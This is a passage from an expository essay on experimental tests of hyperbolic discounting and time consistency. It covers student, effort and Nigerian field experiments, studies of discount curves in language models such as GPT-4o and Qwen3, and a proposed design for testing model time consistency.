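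These small numbers are weaker evidence against hyperbolic discounting than they look, because the lists were coarse. In week 0, the average student wanted $103.68 to wait a week instead of taking $100 immediately. An equally impatient student with plain hyperbolic weights would want $103.21 if both payments were four weeks later. The difference is less than half the gap between adjacent lines on the list, so the lists would often record identical answers. They are better at detecting a sharp drop in weight between the present and everything later, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Also, no student answered the same list twice on the same day, so some apparent changes of mind may be careless answers.

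### Trust and cash

Halevy suggests that doubts about payment explain the choices of many of the students who were consistent but not stationary. A student who does not yet trust the experimenter might refuse to wait until next week for money, but be willing to wait another week for money that has proved safe for four weeks. As when the risk of ending is unknown, the student learns from the payment's survival and has no reason to change the plan. Other students may have expected to miss more classes towards the end of term, which would make them less patient about later dates. Of the 15 students who were consistent but not stationary, about half were more patient about later dates and half were less patient.

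Halevy's *Supplement to “Time Consistency”* (2015) reports an earlier experiment, with lower stakes, that offers some support. Four of the 28 students in the first wave were consistent but not stationary, compared with none of the 30 in the second. Halevy suspected that trust had grown during the experiment, so in the main experiment he gave students the consent form 48 hours in advance to build trust sooner. But the groups were small, and the difference could be due to chance.

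A shortage of cash may explain other cases. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and only four of them were time-invariant. If these students were short of money on one of the two days, their answers reflect that shortage more than their attitude to time. Excluding all 25 raises the share of consistent students from 48 to 55 per cent. Still, 15 of the remaining 53 students with stationary preferences were inconsistent, and neither trust nor a shortage of cash obviously explains their answers.

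### Money or effort

Some economists object to money as a reward in these experiments. Discounting models describe how people value satisfaction at different times, but people can save or borrow, so they need not spend a payment when they receive it. Someone who can borrow at 20 per cent a year should be willing to wait a week for anything above $100.35 instead of taking $100 now. The students wanted far more than that, so either they could not borrow at such a rate or they did not think of the choice this way.

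Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about effort, in which people divided tedious work between dates. On average, people were consistent about money but tended to put off work they had earlier planned to do. Halevy replied that the design might explain the difference, because people made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and revised them online. The payment scheme also used unequal probabilities, which can make choices depend on attitudes to risk. In a replication without the unequal probabilities, the change in planned effort was significant only at high interest rates.

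Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, point out that people learn things between the two dates, which is a problem for both kinds of reward. Suppose a worker has to divide a task between Monday and Tuesday. Doing a share x on Monday takes effort x², and doing the rest on Tuesday takes effort θ(1 − x)². In advance, the worker knows only that θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so they plan to do half on each day. On Monday they learn θ, and the best share for Monday becomes θ/(1 + θ), which is a third if Tuesday will be easy and 60 per cent if it will be hard. On average the worker does 46.7 per cent on Monday instead of the planned 50, which looks like procrastination even though the worker has no present bias.

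Strack and Taubinsky show how much estimates of present bias depend on such assumptions. In their example, which roughly follows the averages in the effort experiment, people plan to do half the work on the earlier day and end up doing 45 per cent. Present bias is measured by β, the extra discount on everything after the present, where 1 means no bias. If people learn the costs of both days at the last moment, as is usually assumed, β is 0.82 with quadratic costs. If they know the earlier day's cost from the start and learn only the later one, β is 0.93 with quadratic costs and 1.11 with cubic ones, so a cost curve somewhere between the two would make them perfectly time-consistent (β = 1). Across all 14 combinations of assumptions they tried, β ranged from 0.15 to 8.17.

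They also reinterpret a well-known experiment with snacks. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only a fifth did so on the day. Suppose a person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling overfed on the day. If they feel overfed, the healthy snack is better by 5; otherwise, the unhealthy one is better by 1. In advance, the healthy snack's expected value is higher by 0.2. On the day, they choose the unhealthy snack 80 per cent of the time, as they could have predicted.

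The main theorem concerns options on a single scale, such as amounts of work, where a person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If researchers observe the person's full ranking in advance, later choices rule out time consistency only if some pair of options is certain to switch order, which experiments rarely find. Offering people a way to commit themselves doesn't solve this problem either. Researchers can estimate the degree of inconsistency if the choice also involves something whose value to the person doesn't change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future.

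Halevy compares a student's answers in week 0 and week 4 regardless of what happened in between. Under Lattimore and Hutter's definition, a student who planned to wait unless the rent fell due, and then took the $100 to pay it, has followed their own policy. Halevy's figures therefore probably overstate how many students were time-inconsistent by that definition.

### A field experiment in Nigeria

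*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a similar test with 240 adults from farming households in rural Nigeria. Each person divided ten vouchers between an earlier date and one a month later. A voucher was worth 200 naira at the later date and between 100 and 200 at the earlier one, and the most a person could receive was about three days' wages. In the first round, people chose between the next day and a month later, and between two and three months later. Two months after that round, interviewers returned unexpectedly and let them revise their choice for the more distant pair of dates.

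The results resemble Halevy's despite the very different setting. About 37 per cent of the participants satisfied all three properties, compared with 35 per cent in Halevy's main experiment. About 44 per cent changed their allocation for the same dates, or 37 per cent ignoring changes of a single voucher. But only 24 per cent failed both stationarity and time consistency, and 10 per cent failed both in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

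The Nigerian study has better evidence about cash, because interviewers recorded the households' finances every week. Janssens and colleagues picked out people who had little access to informal credit and had lost more than 80 per cent of their wealth between the rounds. Of these, 47 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else, became less patient about the same dates without having shown any present bias in the first round. An unexpected loss would have the same effect on someone with geometric weights who could not borrow.

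The design differed from Halevy's in two ways. The earliest payment was always the next day, so the experiment could not detect a drop in weight between today and tomorrow. Interviewers also showed people their earlier choice before asking for the new one, whereas Halevy kept it hidden. This may have encouraged some people to repeat their earlier choice, making them look more consistent than they were.

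### A hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o

Experiments on language models have so far mainly adapted the static tests. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay of n months, they estimated the multiple of $1,000, M(n), at which a model was equally likely to choose either option, and used 1/M(n) as the discount weight for that delay. If a model was equally likely to choose $1,000 now or $2,000 in 12 months, the weight at 12 months would be 0.5.

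They then fitted a geometric and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights. The hyperbolic curve fit the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while the geometric curve fit them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved and the geometric fit got worse as scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, increased. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models from the main analysis if their answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend does not describe those models.

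The result is evidence about the shape of a discount curve, not directly about time consistency, because the sooner payment was always immediate and the model always chose from the same point in time. An agent that discounted hyperbolically from a fixed start time would give the same answers and never abandon a plan. GPT-4o may also have been reproducing what people typically say about money and waiting, in which case the curve reflects its training text.

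Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The hyperbolic shape doesn't show this either, because the weight depends more on κ. With κ = 1 per month, a hyperbolic agent gives a reward 60 months away a weight of 0.016, while a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55. The measured weights, 1/M(n), are also accurate only if $2,000 is worth exactly twice as much to the model as $1,000. If it is worth less than that, the model discounts the future less than 1/M(n) suggests.

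It is unclear how much the discount curves depend on the wording of the questions. To test preferences in general, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The values that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini assigned to outcomes stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the tests did not cover the discount curves, and a high correlation would not confirm their shape. At delays of 1, 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months, a hyperbolic curve with κ = 0.1 and a geometric one with γ = 0.95 have a correlation of 0.99, so rewording could turn one into the other while the correlation stayed high.

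### Models that ask less for a longer wait

Some models do not produce a sensible discount curve at all. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave models choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, and fitted the formula

chance of waiting = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

where the delay is the time between the two payments, the premium is the percentage by which the later one is larger, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. They concentrated on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because models without this step often failed basic tests of coherent preference.

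Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, required a lower premium for a longer delay. Taken literally, this means it would require more money to wait a week than to wait a year. The larger Qwen3-8B required a higher premium for a longer delay, as expected, but it discounted only weakly over short periods. Two models from one family are too few to show whether size made the difference.

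The formula cannot show which discount function a model uses. When a model is equally likely to wait or not, the formula makes the required premium a linear function of the delay. If that line starts at zero, the later payment has a weight of 1/(1 + κ × delay), so every model with orderly answers appears hyperbolic. The formula also has no term for the delay before the sooner payment. It treats a choice between today and next month the same as a choice between a year from now and a month after that, so the analysis assumes stationarity instead of testing it.

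Tak and colleagues also found that presentation can change a model's choices, an effect that anyone measuring discounting would have to rule out. In one test, a model chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then saw the same options in reverse order. The model failed if it changed its answer, and models that reasoned first failed less often across the set of such tests. In a task about unknown odds, a version of Olmo3 chose mostly by the order in which the options appeared. Qwen3-4B turned down almost every gamble when the prompt told it to feel afraid. These last two results concern risk rather than delay, but a researcher could easily mistake similar effects for impatience.

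### Changing the date of the question

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Tak and colleagues report asking a model to choose between the same two dated payments on different days. This test would be much easier to run on a model than on students or farmers, because the researcher can state the date in the prompt. One prompt could say that today is 1 March and offer $100 on 29 March or $108 on 5 April, and a second could offer the same payments but say that today is 29 March. A third, saying that today is 1 March and offering $100 today or $108 on 8 March, would complete the set of three questions that Halevy used.

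Such a test would avoid some of the problems that make the human results hard to interpret. The model doesn't get hungry or run out of cash between the two prompts, and the researcher can keep everything except the date the same. The researcher can also ask each question hundreds of times. If the answers differ no more between dates than between repetitions on the same date, there is no sign of inconsistency.

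The researcher would have to decide whether to show the model its earlier answer. If each prompt starts a new conversation, the model has no plan to keep, and the test measures only whether its preferences at the two dates agree. If the prompt includes the earlier answer, the model may repeat it to appear consistent, as Halevy feared students would. Comparing the two versions would help separate stable preferences from a tendency to repeat earlier answers. The amounts and wording should also differ from the standard examples, since the model has probably been trained on many discussions of choosing between $100 today and $110 later.

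Even a clean result would only show how a model answers questions about money it cannot spend. GPT-4o's answers could reflect advice it would give a user, an imitation of human impatience or a calculation with an assumed interest rate. During a long task, a model's choices also depend on its instructions, how it was rewarded in training and how well it keeps track of what it is doing. An agent whose answers about money fit hyperbolic discounting could therefore still finish a month of work as planned. Another could give answers that fit geometric discounting but stop a task early because its training had a tight limit on turns.

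A closer test would therefore build the delay into the task. An agent in a simulated environment could collect 10 points at step 5 or keep going and collect 16 at step 8, knowing all the rules from the start. In some runs it would have to make a binding choice at step 0, and in others it could choose at step 5. Nothing new happens between those steps, so an agent that usually commits to the 16 at step 0 but usually takes the 10 when it can choose at step 5 would be behaving time-inconsistently, unless it had lost track of the rules by then.
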